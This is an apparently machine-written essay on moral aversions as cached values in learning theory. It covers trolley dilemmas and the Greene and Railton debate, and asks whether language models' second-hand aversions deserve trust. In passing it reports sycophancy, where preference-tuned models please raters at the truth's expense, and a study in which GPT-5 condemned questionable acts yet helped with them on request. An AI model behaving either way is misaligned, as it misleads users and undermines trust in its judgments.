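# Moral aversions that language models learn second-hand, and whether their origin discredits them

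## Cached moral values in people and in language models

A moral aversion is a reluctance to perform or approve a type of act, such as hitting someone, lying to a friend or pushing a stranger from a height. People often still feel it when they can see that a particular act would do more good than harm. Some psychologists explain these aversions with a theory of learning that computer scientists first developed for machines. They describe an aversion as a cached value, which is a stored rating of how good or bad a kind of act is in a kind of situation. The rating summarizes how such acts turned out before, and a person uses it without working out what the act will lead to.

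Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce moral judgments that show some of the same aversions. The models learned these aversions from human-written text and human ratings, not from pushing people and seeing what happened. Whether this origin should lower our trust in the aversions depends on how a cached value forms, first in people and then in models.

### The switch and the footbridge

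The standard test cases come from philosophy. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge beside a large man and can save the five only by pushing him into the trolley's path. Both cases trade one life for five, yet people judge them differently. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a horticultural population in Nicaragua, cites earlier samples in which about four-fifths accepted pulling the lever and about half accepted pushing the man. McDonald, Defever and Navarrete (2017), in *Killing for the greater good*, summarize the survey evidence as showing that most people judge pushing wrong. The gap between the two cases is well established, even though the share who accept pushing is uncertain. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals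 and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three such dilemmas and found the same qualitative pattern in every country, though its strength varied widely.

Another variant helps explain the gap. The bystander on the bridge can flip a switch that opens a trapdoor under the large man, who still dies and whose body still stops the trolley. Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, notes that people accept this much more readily than pushing him, though less readily than diverting the trolley onto a man on a side track. Physical contact and using the man's body as the means of rescue therefore both seem to matter, though neither changes the number of deaths. A theory of these judgments has to explain why features of the act affect them even when the outcome is the same.

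### Two ways of learning what to do

*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, by Kool, Cushman and Gershman, begins with the example of a journey home from work. Someone who has taken the same route hundreds of times takes it out of habit. If their partner has asked for toilet paper, they need to plan a route that passes the shop, because habit would take them straight home. Habit and planning correspond to two families of learning algorithm.

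A model-based learner builds an internal model of its surroundings, which records the actions available in each situation, the situation each action leads to, and the reward found there. ("Model" here means this internal map, not a language model.) The learner chooses by looking ahead along the possible paths and taking the one with the best expected result. If a road closes, for example, it corrects one entry in the model and plans again. Planning this way can take a lot of computation, because the number of paths grows very quickly with the number of choices.

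A model-free learner has no map. For each act in each situation it keeps one number, the act's value, and it tends to pick the act with the highest number. After each try it corrects that number by a simple rule:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error. If the learner has rated an act at 1.3 and the act then brings a reward of 2.0, the error is 0.7. The learning rate is the share of this error that the learner corrects. If the rating moves to 1.5, that share is a little under 30 per cent, and a second reward of 2.0 would lift the rating to about 1.64. The learner doesn't need to remember each occasion, because the rating blends past rewards and gives the most recent ones the most weight. At this learning rate, the latest reward makes up about 29 per cent of the rating, the one before it about 20 per cent and the one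 before that about 15 per cent. A rating changes only when new reward information comes in, so an act that the learner rated badly long ago and has avoided ever since keeps its bad rating, whatever has changed in the meantime.

The rule so far covers only acts that are rewarded at once, but most useful acts are rewarded later. The standard remedy is to treat the value of the next act as a reward. Suppose a corridor has a prize worth 10 at its east end, and a learner starts with every value at zero and a learning rate of one half. On the first trip, the last step east earns the prize, and its value rises to 5. On the second trip, the step before it earns no prize but leads to a step worth 5, so its value rises to 2.5. On the third trip, the step before that one rises to 1.25. After enough trips, every step towards the prize has a high value. The learner can then walk to the prize without error,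 although it has no record that one step leads to the next or that a prize lies at the end.

Psychologists demonstrate this missing record in rats with a procedure called devaluation. They train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then take it out of the box, feed it until it loses interest in eating, and put it straight back. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing the lever for food it no longer wants. This makes sense if the rat holds a high rating for "press the lever in this box" but nothing that ties the rating to food, so the rating stays the same when the food loses its worth. Under other conditions rats stop pressing, as a learner with a map would, so the same animal can evidently do both. Kool and colleagues add that long overtraining makes behaviour insensitive to devaluation, which they treat as a hallmark of habit.

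People also use both model-free and model-based learning. In a task that Kool and colleagues review, players choose between two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other planet otherwise, and each planet offers a further choice with a slowly changing chance of a reward. The two kinds of learning lead to different choices after a ship lands on its unusual planet and the player wins. A model-free learner takes the same ship again because that choice was rewarded, while a model-based learner switches to the other ship because it is more likely to return to the planet where the player won. Human players show a mix of the two patterns, but the model-based part almost disappeared when experimenters made them hold numbers in memory while playing.

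The word "cached" also comes from this literature. Kool and colleagues write that a model-free learner stores its values in a look-up table or in a function approximator, a formula with adjustable numbers that can rate even situations the learner has not met in exactly that form. Either way, the learner retrieves values quickly but revises them slowly.

### From levers to pushing a man

Crockett applies the distinction to the footbridge case. A model-based evaluation compares one death if the person is pushed with five if not, and so favours pushing. A model-free evaluation returns the value stored for that combination of situation and act, which is low for pushing a person but high for pushing a door. Young children learn that hitting and pushing lead to punishment and to the distress of the child they hurt. Instruction and observation can also set such values, which complicates the idea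 that they come from experience. Flipping a switch has no comparable history, so the two evaluations conflict over the footbridge but hardly at all over the switch, which is the pattern found in surveys.

Crockett's account also includes a third system, a reflex to hold back when something bad is in prospect, which she calls Pavlovian after the physiologist Ivan Pavlov. She compares the three systems to experts who each "vote", in that the brain adds up their values for each act and turns the totals into probabilities of choosing. In the simplest version of that last step, a total of −1 for pushing and 0 for standing still would give pushing a 27 per cent chance. Crockett regards model-free values as open to retraining and the reflex as fixed. If she is right, some of the reluctance to push on the footbridge comes from the reflex rather than from a cached value.

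Crockett also uses the reflex to explain the trapdoor case. When people look ahead, they tend to stop following a branch once it reaches something bad, which researchers call pruning. In the side-track case, the man's death is on a separate branch from the rescue of the five, so people can prune it and still consider the rescue. In the trapdoor case, the rescue comes after the death on the same branch, so pruning at the death removes the rescue from view. Crockett supports her theory with published findings. For example, stress shifts control from planning towards habit and also makes people more likely to reject killing one person to save five. But such evidence doesn't favour her theory over an older account that sets emotion against reason, which predicts much the same results.

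Cushman, Gray and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Simulating Murder*. They wanted to separate two explanations of why harming people is unpleasant. The aversion might be to the outcome, the victim's pain, or to the act itself, because similar acts have often gone together with someone's distress. They call the second possibility action aversion, and they tested it using pretend harms. One group of the 108 participants performed five of these on a research assistant or a prop: hitting a shin with a hammer (a plastic pipe lay under the trouser leg), smashing a rubber hand with a rock, firing a fake metal handgun into the assistant's face, drawing a rubber knife across his throat, and smacking a realistic baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do these things. A third made similar movements without a pretend victim, such as hammering an imaginary nail or cutting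 a cardboard loaf. The experimenter told everyone that no harm would occur.

The researchers measured how much the participants' blood vessels tightened, a response associated with negative stress. In the minute before each act, vascular resistance rose by an average of 75 units in those about to perform a pretend harm, 34 in those about to watch one, and 29 in those about to do something harmless. Before the first act, the rises were already about 90, 31 and 30 units. If the participants had been reacting to an imagined injury, watching should have been about as stressful as doing, because the imagined injury is the same. Cushman and colleagues conclude that part of the aversion is to the act itself and persists in people who know that nothing will come of it. In this respect the participants resemble the rat at the lever.

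The result calls for some caution because the study lost 33 people's physiological data to equipment faults, experimenter errors and implausible readings, and the spread in individual reactions was about as large as the group averages. On a questionnaire afterwards, those who had performed the acts reported no more distress than those who had watched, so the effect appeared in blood vessel measurements but not in self-reports. The evidence linking these reactions to moral judgment is weaker still. Participants with stronger bodily reactions were less willing to endorse sacrificing one person for several (a correlation of −0.32), but the link was strongest among those who had only watched. McDonald and colleagues later put 222 students through the switch and footbridge cases in virtual reality. Skin measurements showed more arousal when saving the five required personal force, and higher arousal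 went with less willingness to act, but a test of whether arousal explained the difference between the two cases was not significant.

Neither experiment shows that the aversion is learned. McDonald and colleagues mention two evolutionary explanations. Violence at close quarters may trigger old mechanisms that humans share with other primates, or a dread of using one's hands may have protected reputations, since a person who pushes someone can hardly deny it afterwards. Both fit the pretend-harm result as well as a history of playground punishments does. In its favour, the learning account relies on mechanisms known from other behaviour and explains why an act with no such history can leave people unmoved. Cushman and colleagues give the example of signing an order for torture, which lacks every physical feature that people associate with a victim's distress. Still, the claim that human aversions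 summarise past outcomes is a hypothesis, though a well-motivated one.

### How a language model comes by its aversions

A language model is a large network of numbers that training adjusts. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) lists the usual stages of training: pretraining on internet-scale data, instruction tuning, and reinforcement learning with human feedback. The first two can be treated as one here, because instruction tuning mostly applies the same method as pretraining to example answers that developers have chosen.

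In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token the writer used. For example, suppose a novel contains the sentence "Pushing him would have been murder." If the model gave "murder" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. At 0.2, it would have been about 1.6. The program changes the network's numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and it repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

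This signal rewards the network for predicting what the writer wrote. The penalty would be the same if the novelist had been joking or had never thought about the matter. The network can still learn about outcomes, because human text is full of accident reports, trrecords of trials and memoirs, and a network that predicts them well has to learn a good deal about what happens to people who fall from bridges. But the training program scores only the prediction of the report's text, so an invented report in the same words would change the network in exactly the same way.

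The second stage, preference tuning, trains the model to give answers that human raters, or other models standing in for them, prefer. In a common version, raters see two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a separate scoring network, usually assuming that a rater's chance of preferring one answer depends on the gap between the two scores. With a gap of 1, raters should choose the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent of the time. The language model then produces new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes the effect as a shift in the model's probabilities towards desirable answers. It also notes a side effect called sycophancy, in which the model gives answers that appeal to raters at the expense of the truth.

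This procedure uses a reward in the technical sense and has the same outline as the rat's training, with an output, a score and an adjustment. But the model earns its score by writing an answer. A model that condemns pushing the man gets a high score if raters like to read that, and nothing in the procedure depends on what pushing him leads to. Raters may know from experience what violence does and rate accordingly, but that knowledge reaches the model only as a preference for one piece of text over another. Developers also train many recent models on tasks with checkable results, such as programming and mathematics. In those tasks the model is scored on the outcome of its own work, but that outcome is a program that runs or a proof that holds, and no one is hurt or helped.

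So neither stage gives the model outcome feedback on the acts that moral judgments concern, meaning information about what an act led to that can change how the learner later rates such acts. A child who pushes another child and sees him cry forms a first-hand cache, a cached value learned from outcomes the learner experienced. Any cache a language model has is second-hand, learned from what others say, show or approve.

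### What "cached" can mean for a model

When applied to a language model, "cached value" refers only to whatever in the network functions as a stored rating of an act. If a model reliably answers that pushing the man is wrong, and the answer does not come from weighing the deaths, then something in the network has that function. It need not be a table of acts and ratings, because a neural network is a function approximator, one of the two forms of storage that Kool and colleagues mention. The analogy with a model-free learner is only partial, though, since that learner outputs values of acts, while pretraining makes the network output probabilities of words. Models can also write out their reasoning and count the lives before they answer, so a given verdict need not come from a cache.

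Language models' moral judgments do resemble people's, though the resemblance is unevenly documented. *A moral Turing test* gave a standard set of dilemmas to 30 people and to two GPT-3.5 models, now long out of date, and reports that the models reproduced the human difference between hands-on and impersonal harm. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested GPT-5 and concludes that the structure of intuitive moral judgment can emerge from linguistic data alone. The same study also found a split between judgment and action that has no counterpart in the pretend-harm experiment. When GPT-5 could act as an agent, it consistently condemned the questionable acts but frequently helped with them on request, though it refused outright in a control case with openly malicious intent. Action aversion in people is mainly a reluctance to perform the act, and GPT-5 showed little of that reluctance toward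 the questionable acts, even though it disapproved of them.

Haas and co-authors, in a 2026 paper in *Nature*, call the general difficulty the facsimile problem. As Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) report it in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, nothing in the design of a language model guarantees that the process behind a moral answer has the same structure as the reasoning the answer appears to reflect. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) instead summarizes the problem as a model imitating the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath, while *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes it as an observer's difficulty in telling reasoning from the reproduction of training patterns. Haas and co-authors therefore distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral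 competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," Joshua May, a co-author and philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told the university's news outlet, UAB Reporter (2026).

According to UAB Reporter, the *Nature* paper cites a case in which models gave different and even opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed from multiple choice to a short free reply. A cached rating of an act should not depend on the format of the reply, so at least some of these verdicts are very unlikely to come from one. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) analysed the moral explanations of 13 models and found that nearly all used the language of the highest stages of moral development, roughly the reverse of the human distribution. In some models, the stated justification did not match the choice. The paper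 suggests that alignment training taught the models how mature reasoning sounds, but calls this an inference from correlation.

Other evidence points the other way. Henselmans and colleagues questioned nine models about their verdicts on 200 difficult dilemmas. The models' defences of their reasoning scored well above the minimum of the scale, although in at least a fifth of the dilemmas each model argued for its verdict differently from how it had reached it. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* re-examines the most substantial negative test so far and reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. None of these studies settles what happens inside a model when it rejects pushing the man. A human-like answer is therefore weak evidence of a human-like process, and any argument that credits or discredits a model's aversion because of how people form theirs must separately establish that the model's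 process is similar.

The philosopher Peter Railton defends people's moral intuitions as products of experience, while the psychologist Joshua Greene doubts that the experience was of the right kind. Applying this dispute to language models requires a further inference that neither argument supplies, and it could go in three directions. First, the defence could fail to apply, because it relies on people having learned from the outcomes of actions, and a model has experienced no such outcomes. Second, the case against the aversions could become stronger, because learning from text and ratings adds new errors to those people already make. Third, the model could inherit human reliability, because a faithful copy of a rating that tracks harm will also track harm, whether or not the copier ever saw any.

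## How human moral caches are debunked and defended

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief deserves less trust because whatever produced it does not track whether it is true. Some debunking is uncontroversial. *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* gives the example of judging people's acts purely by their race, or by whether one is fond of them, which few would call reliable. The case is less clear when someone's aversion to pushing people comes from years of seeing what pushing does. A rehabilitation argument is an argument that such an aversion deserves some credit because it comes from learning that is sensitive to experience.

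### Learning from experience

Defenders of moral intuition start from expertise outside morality. In *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?*, Allman and Woodward (2008) describe a novice nurse in a neonatal intensive care ward who was looking after a premature baby. The baby seemed stable, though a little lethargic. An experienced colleague thought the baby "just looked funny", noticed mottled skin and a rounded belly, and told the doctor that the baby was in serious trouble. The baby was developing sepsis, which would probably have killed her without immediate treatment. The experienced nurse had judged many babies before and learned from independent tests whether she was right. This feedback improved her judgment, although she may well have been unable to write down the rule she was following.

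Their other example is the Iowa Gambling Task, a laboratory card game. Some decks offer large wins but lose money overall, and others pay off in the long run. Players' skin responses show an aversion to the bad decks before they consciously decide to avoid them. People with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in emotion, lack these responses and keep drawing from the bad decks. Some do so even after they realize they are losing.

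Allman and Woodward, whose 2007 companion paper covers the neurobiology in more detail, think that a moral aversion can work in the same way. Real moral choices involve other people, who react to what one does and whose motives one has to guess. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers and offers to spare nineteen if a visitor, Jim, kills one. Philosophers usually assume that the captain will keep his word, but a real Jim would have to ask whether a man willing to murder twenty people keeps his promises, and whether he wants to draw Jim into further crimes. Conscious reasoning handles only a few such considerations at a time, and a trained feeling may take in more.

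The evidence for this moral version is thinner than the evidence from card games. Allman and Woodward describe a patient with frontal brain damage from an early age who watched an interview with a concentration camp survivor. The survivor and two other boys had promised to stick together, but when one began to limp and soldiers shot him, the others were too frightened to protest. The patient listed pain, anger and sadness among the survivor's feelings, but not the guilt or shame that other viewers put in their top three. She rated the boys' conduct as mildly acceptable, because "either three people would die, or just one." Allman and Woodward acknowledge that her verdict may be right, but she seems not to have considered the promise or the friendship. The case suggests that emotion helps people notice such considerations, but it involves only one patient and doesn't show that people with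 intact emotions weigh them correctly.

Allman and Woodward make a modest claim for moral intuitions, which they compare to alarm bells. An intuition is a reason to look harder at a situation, but it can be a false alarm. They trust an intuition more when it comes from experience with real events like the one at issue, whether that experience is direct or comes from living in a society where the practice is common or from other people's accounts. On torture, for example, they would give more weight to the intuitions of John McCain, who had suffered it, than to those of Dick Cheney.

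Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, argues more broadly against the view that moral feelings are fast, automatic, push-button responses. He describes the affective system as a flexible learning system that keeps updating its evaluation of a person's options. His extended example, which Greene (2017) retells in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, is a fictional defence lawyer in a murder trial. She has presented strong evidence in her usual detached and meticulous style, but she increasingly senses that she is losing the jury. At first she can't say why. Eventually she abandons the style, speaks from conviction, and wins. Her feeling drew on years of dealing with people in and out of court, and was neither a reflex nor a reasoned conclusion.

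Railton also reinterprets a story that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt made famous. Mark and Julie, an adult brother and sister, decide to have sex once, using several forms of contraception, and it brings them closer. Most people condemn this even after they run out of reasons, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. Railton replies that the siblings were playing Russian roulette with their relationship. Playing Russian roulette is foolish even if you survive, so people may be responding correctly to a risk that they can't put into words. This defence works because Haidt specified that things turned out well but not how likely that was. If he had also stipulated that there was never any risk, Railton would need a different reply.

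### Ratings or models

These arguments are compatible with moral aversions being cached values, but Railton (2017) goes further. He argues in *Moral Learning* that people learn moral evaluations by building models of the physical and social world, including models of how others fare. He draws on experiments with rats in mazes. When a rat rests after exploring a maze, the cells that make up its mental map become active again and begin to trace short cuts the rat has never taken. If people do something similar with social situations, a quick moral feeling could be a model's output, reflecting what the act is likely to lead to, rather than a cached value.

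Railton's evidence includes informal polls on variants of the trolley problem, which he presented in a 2016 lecture and which Blumenthal-Barby's *In Defense of Intuition* reports. Roughly 70 per cent of people would flip the switch, and roughly 30 per cent would push the man off the footbridge. In a third case, a passenger stepping off a bus sees terrorists with bombs about to rush in and can stop them by pushing the man in front of him into them, and about 70 per cent would push. In a fourth, a bystander can save five people by beckoning to a man, who will step onto the track and be hit instead, and only about 30 per cent would beckon. If people were averse to pushing as such, we would expect fewer to push in the third case and more to beckon in the fourth.

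Railton then asked people to imagine that the person who acted was a friend. They said they would trust him about as much as before if he flipped the switch, less if he pushed the man from the footbridge or beckoned, and more if he pushed the man from the bus. Railton infers that people judge the act by simulating the kind of person who would do it. But people may equally well have decided first that an act was wrong and then lowered their trust in whoever did it. Greene answers that the bus case adds many other factors, and that the push may still set off a negative response which the context makes easy to override. He grants that intention, physical force and the other features found so far need not fully determine the feeling. The polls are evidence against a crude cache with a single entry for pushing, but they are consistent with both a model and a cache with finer entries, such as one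 for pushing an innocent bystander and another for pushing someone during an attack.

### Good data and a good trainer

Greene accepts much of the rehabilitation argument. He had earlier suggested that an innate response to hands-on harm explained the footbridge judgments, but he now thinks learning plays the dominant role. He also grants, in passing, that culture and genes carry the results of trial and error too. But he argues that learning produces good intuitions only when the learner has good data and a good trainer. Good data means a sufficiently representative set of cases. A good trainer is a source of feedback, not necessarily a person, aligned with the values of whoever ultimately evaluates the result. If either is missing, even a very sophisticated learning process will produce unreliable intuitions.

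Both conditions depend on the purpose. Greene points out that learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone for the Mediterranean but not for ice fishing in Manitoba. A fishing instructor can only say which fish are worth catching if she knows whether the aim is to eat them, sell them or keep the stock healthy.

He illustrates the failures with rats. A rat that has learned its way through a maze by habit will go wrong when the experimenter moves the cheese. This is a problem of bad data, because the rat's training cases no longer match its situation. Bad training is a worse problem. Suppose a rat's favourite food contains a tasteless poison that builds up slowly until it kills. Each meal is rewarding and strengthens the habit, so more experience makes things worse. A rat with a mental map is in the same danger until the map includes the poison, but it could at least use that information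 if it got it.

Railton emphasizes how flexible affective learning is. Greene replies that an intuition can form flexibly, over many years and varied cases, and still be rigid when it is used. Someone on the footbridge can override the horror of pushing, but can't make it go away by noting that five people will live. Greene accepts that some feelings may come from unconscious models, but argues that these feelings can be rigid too. If a new grammatical construction became correct tomorrow, it would still sound wrong to native speakers, whether they had learned their grammar as a set of habits or as a model. So even if Railton is right about models, it doesn't follow that moral feelings adjust when the facts change.

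### Everyday life and disputes between groups

Greene thinks both conditions usually hold in everyday life. He calls everyday moral problems "Me vs. Us" because they set a person's own interests against those of the people around them. The norms that children learn first, such as not hitting, stealing, lying or breaking promises, deal with these problems. The cases are plentiful and resemble the ones a person will meet later. Greene concludes that our intuitions do "a pretty good job" with such problems, and he places both of Railton's examples among them. The lawyer has had a lifetime of practice in reading people. The aversion to incest reflects evolutionary and cultural experience of its dangers, and although contraception removes the danger of diseased offspring, the danger to the relationship remains.

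This is a large concession, but a qualified one. Greene, a consequentialist, regards everyday moral feelings as good habits that are ultimately judged by their results. Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right ultimately depends only on its consequences, and utilitarianism is the version that counts everyone's well-being equally. Freiman (2015), in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, argues that Greene must go further, because his own arguments imply that people will meet utilitarian standards in their personal conduct only if they accept the relevant intuitions as correct and not merely as useful. This might be because someone who regards her aversion to lying as a rule of thumb will be tempted to reconsider it whenever a lie looks profitable. But Freiman presents this as an internal criticism of Greene, and it leaves open whether the intuitions are correct.

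Greene expects bad training in disputes between groups, which he calls "Us vs. Them". Groups disagree about how to punish, how to share, and which texts and people have authority, and someone who grows up in one group gets most of their feedback from its other members. In Greene's example, a sensitive learner may pick up that believing in climate change, or doubting it, brings little reward "around here". The learner then knows how to get along with the neighbours but hasn't found out whether the climate is changing. A more capable learner would fit in even better without getting any closer to the truth.

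Greene makes the same point about morality by rewriting Railton's courtroom story. The defendant belongs to a disadvantaged minority. In Greene's version, the prosecutor is even more attuned to the jury than the defence lawyer is. He plays subtly on its racial fears, and the jury convicts an innocent man. He has the same skill as the defence lawyer and acquired it in the same way. That skill explains why each of them was persuasive, but the lawyer in the original story also happened to be on the right side.

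Railton offers the rapid change in American attitudes to same-sex marriage as a counterexample. He suggests that people changed their minds largely through feeling, as they came to empathize with relatives, friends and colleagues who came out. Greene finds this plausible but thinks the case may be unusual, because gay people are regularly born into families that are hostile to them, whereas a white couple with strong racial biases will not unexpectedly have a Black child. If this explanation is right, the example fits Greene's conditions rather well, since people's feelings improved where they met and cared about those whom their old feelings had harmed. Affective learning can therefore correct a group's prejudices, but only when the right feedback reaches the group's members, and the boundaries between groups often block that feedback.

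### Contrived cases

Greene argues that people's aversion to violence is no guide to the footbridge case. They learned it in a world where violence nearly always has bad results, but the case requires them to suppose that an act of lethal violence is guaranteed to have the best possible result. Greene makes the same objection to the argument that utilitarianism could endorse slavery. He asks whether anyone would agree to be a slave for half their life in order to own one for the other half. If nobody would, then a world in which slavery maximizes happiness is very unlike ours, and the horror of slavery we learned in our world is no guide to it.

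On this point the defenders largely agree with him. Nine years earlier, Allman and Woodward had applied similar reasoning to the "ticking bomb" case, in which torturing a captured terrorist is certain to reveal where the bomb is and will never lead to torture elsewhere. They suggest that real torture is an unreliable way to get the truth, and that it spreads once someone authorizes it. Intuitions formed by experience will reflect those facts. Someone who considers the ticking bomb may carry over a reaction to ordinary torture, in which case the example adds nothing. Or the reaction may change in response to the stipulations, but then the change isn't based on anything the person has learned. Allman and Woodward also doubt that philosophers can solve the problem by comparing cases that differ in only one respect. People have little insight into what causes their reactions, so they can't tell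 whether features of real cases are still influencing them.

The disagreement is about what should replace intuition in such cases. Greene would use explicit reasoning about consequences, which he regards as model-based thinking applied to the foundations of morality. Allman and Woodward would rely on real cases, research on how torture or collaboration with a murderer usually goes, and the intuitions of people who have been through it. They add that pushing the man is far from obviously best once a consequentialist considers motives and other people's likely reactions. They may be right about real bridges, where nobody could be sure that one body would stop a trolley. But Greene is asking about the case as described. For that case he needs to show that consequences are what matters, and a fault in the competing intuition can't establish that by itself.

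### What good learning does not guarantee

In a passage that Greene quotes, Railton writes that statistical learning and empathy "are not magic" and give only a provisional justification, which further evidence can defeat. If a person's experience is impoverished, unrepresentative or biased, their feelings will be too, and Railton names racism as a critical failing. Greene therefore describes the dispute as one of emphasis, and compares it to an earlier exchange in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein found that they did not disagree about expert intuition. The difference in emphasis still matters. Greene assumes, explicitly without defending it, that moral philosophy should above all settle moral disagreements. Anyone who shares that aim will be most interested in the cases where intuition is weakest, while someone who wants to understand and justify the morality that people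 already share has more reason to be optimistic about intuition.

*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a paper in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, responds to both Railton and Woodward and Allman. It accepts that surprisingly sophisticated learning mechanisms produce our moral intuitions, but denies that philosophers may therefore appeal to those intuitions in an argument without giving reasons to trust them. An invented example shows why sophisticated learning doesn't guarantee reliable intuitions. A pollster with flawless statistical methods phones only people who have landlines. Her estimate is rational given the answers she has, but it may be badly wrong about the young because even flawless methods can't supply missing evidence.

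This conclusion is weaker than Greene's, since it doesn't imply that any particular intuition is mistaken, but it conflicts with Railton's view of where to start. If learning gives an intuition provisional justification, the intuition counts until someone finds a reason against it. According to the *Australasian Journal* paper, a philosopher who relies on the intuition must instead give a reason for it first. This difference matters a good deal for intuitions about disputed practices or strange hypotheticals, because the person who has them often can't say where they came from. It hardly matters for an aversion to hitting people, since most of us have seen what hitting does and can easily give a reason.

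Joshua May's defence of moral judgment does not depend on this point. In work summarized in May (2019), he argues that reasoning has a foundational role in moral thought, and he bases his reply to debunking arguments on that claim. If he is right, we could still have moral knowledge even if the learning behind our feelings were poor. But this kind of defence helps least with aversions that persist after people run out of reasons for them, like the one to Mark and Julie's behaviour.

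### From outcomes to wrongness

Suppose that both of Greene's conditions hold. A child pushes another child, sees him cry, and comes to dislike pushing. The child has observed that pushing hurts, but it follows that pushing is wrong only if other people's pain matters. The learning rule for cached values doesn't supply that premise either, because the size of the reward depends on what the learner finds good or bad. A child who enjoyed the tears would learn from the same outcome to push more often. Outcome feedback is therefore moral evidence only for someone who already accepts that such outcomes matter morally.

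Railton tries to supply this premise without choosing a moral theory. He says that moral thinking, like scientific thinking, aims to be impartial, general, consistent and independent of special authority, and is meant to guide thought and action. Unlike scientific thinking, it also treats harm and benefit to everyone affected as important in themselves. Railton points out that this concern isn't limited to utilitarians. Deontology, the family of theories built around duties, usually includes duties not to harm and to help those in need, and theories of virtue count beneficence and generosity among the central virtues. Allman and Woodward similarly appeal to features of good moral decisions that any plausible theory would recognize, such as anticipating how others will react.

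The premise is modest and few people would reject it, but it establishes only that harm is relevant. If an act can also be wrong for another reason, such as using a person as a mere means, a learner with a perfect record of harms would still miss part of what makes acts wrong.

Debunkers also need a moral premise. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, raised this objection to arguments in which Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer used brain scans to cast doubt on judgments like the one against pushing. Berker argued that such arguments either rest on a bad inference or depend on prior judgments about which features of an act matter morally, and that in the second case the neuroscience adds nothing to the argument.

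Greene's 2017 argument relies more on learning theory than on brain scans, but a version of the objection still applies. The footbridge case has a different net result from ordinary violence, but it still involves one person deliberately killing another who has not consented. If this is what makes ordinary killing wrong, the ordinary cases were representative after all, and the aversion gives the right answer on the bridge. To call the data bad, Greene has to assume that the aversion should track results. He says that his fuller defence of consequentialism is elsewhere, and he accepts that utilitarian judgments also rest on bare claims of value, such as that happiness is good. He stresses that these claims are about goals and not tied to types of act. They therefore can't become outdated in the way a habit can, but that doesn't show that they are true, or that nothing else matters.

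A related difficulty is testing whether a moral intuition is reliable. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, describes ethical sensitivity as a reliable capacity to detect and respond appropriately to ethically relevant features. Moral realists think there are facts about right and wrong that hold whatever anyone believes, so for them an intuition is reliable if it agrees with these facts often enough across the cases in question. But nobody can look up the facts separately, so every test of a moral intuition compares it with some other moral judgment.

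The alternative is to measure intuitions against the values we would hold on reflection. Greene's definition of a good trainer is close to this, because it refers to the values of the ultimate evaluators, "whoever we happen to be". This standard makes testing easier, since people can at least ask whether they still endorse a feeling once they know what produced it. It also makes reliability relative, because two communities with different considered values could reach opposite verdicts on the same aversion, and on this view neither would be mistaken about the facts. The two readings mostly give the same answer when the question is whether an aversion picks out acts that cause needless harm, because almost everyone cares about such harm on reflection and realists generally count it among the moral facts. They are much more likely to give different answers about the footbridge case.

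### How informative an aversion is

The likelihood ratio makes these claims easier to compare. It states how much more often an aversion occurs when an act is harmful than when it is harmless. In an invented example, an aversion arises for 80 per cent of harmful acts and for 20 per cent of harmless ones, where "harmful" means doing more harm than good overall. The ratio is 80 divided by 20, which is 4. To use it, one multiplies the odds that an act is harmful:

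odds after feeling the aversion = odds before × likelihood ratio

If an act was as likely to be harmful as not, the aversion raises the odds of harm from 1:1 to 4:1, and so the chance of harm from 50 to 80 per cent. If only one act in ten is harmful, the same aversion raises the chance from 10 to about 31 per cent. Out of 100 such acts, 8 of the 10 harmful ones and 18 of the 90 harmless ones set it off, so it is right in 8 cases out of 26. It could still be worth heeding if the harm would be serious. If the aversion is equally common for harmful and harmless acts, the ratio is 1 and the aversion provides no information about harm, however strong it feels.

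People may also be able to improve the ratio. Hutton (2024), in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, argues that someone with unreliable emotions can still form moral beliefs reliably if they learn to notice signs that an emotion is unfitting. In the invented example, a person who recognized half of the false alarms as unfitting, and never mistook a true alarm for a false one, would act on the aversion in 80 per cent of harmful cases and 10 per cent of harmless ones, which would double the ratio to 8.

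For everyday acts, Greene and the defenders both put the ratio well above 1. Their remaining disagreement is the one Freiman raises, about whether people should regard such an aversion as correct or only as useful.

For practices that divide groups, Greene's account implies a ratio close to 1. If people recoil from whatever their own group condemns, and the group condemns 60 per cent of harmful practices and 60 per cent of harmless ones, their recoil is no evidence of harm. Railton can answer that the ratio rises when people get to know those affected, as with same-sex marriage. Greene also argues, correctly, that when moral intuitions conflict, at least half of them must be wrong. This is weaker evidence of bad training than it sounds, because good intuitions can also be wrong half the time when they conflict. Suppose two people each have the 80/20 aversion and their errors are independent.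 Each is right about 80 per cent of acts, but they disagree about 32 per cent, and exactly one of them is wrong each time they disagree. The case for bad training has to rest on what groups reward, and Greene's argument is stronger there.

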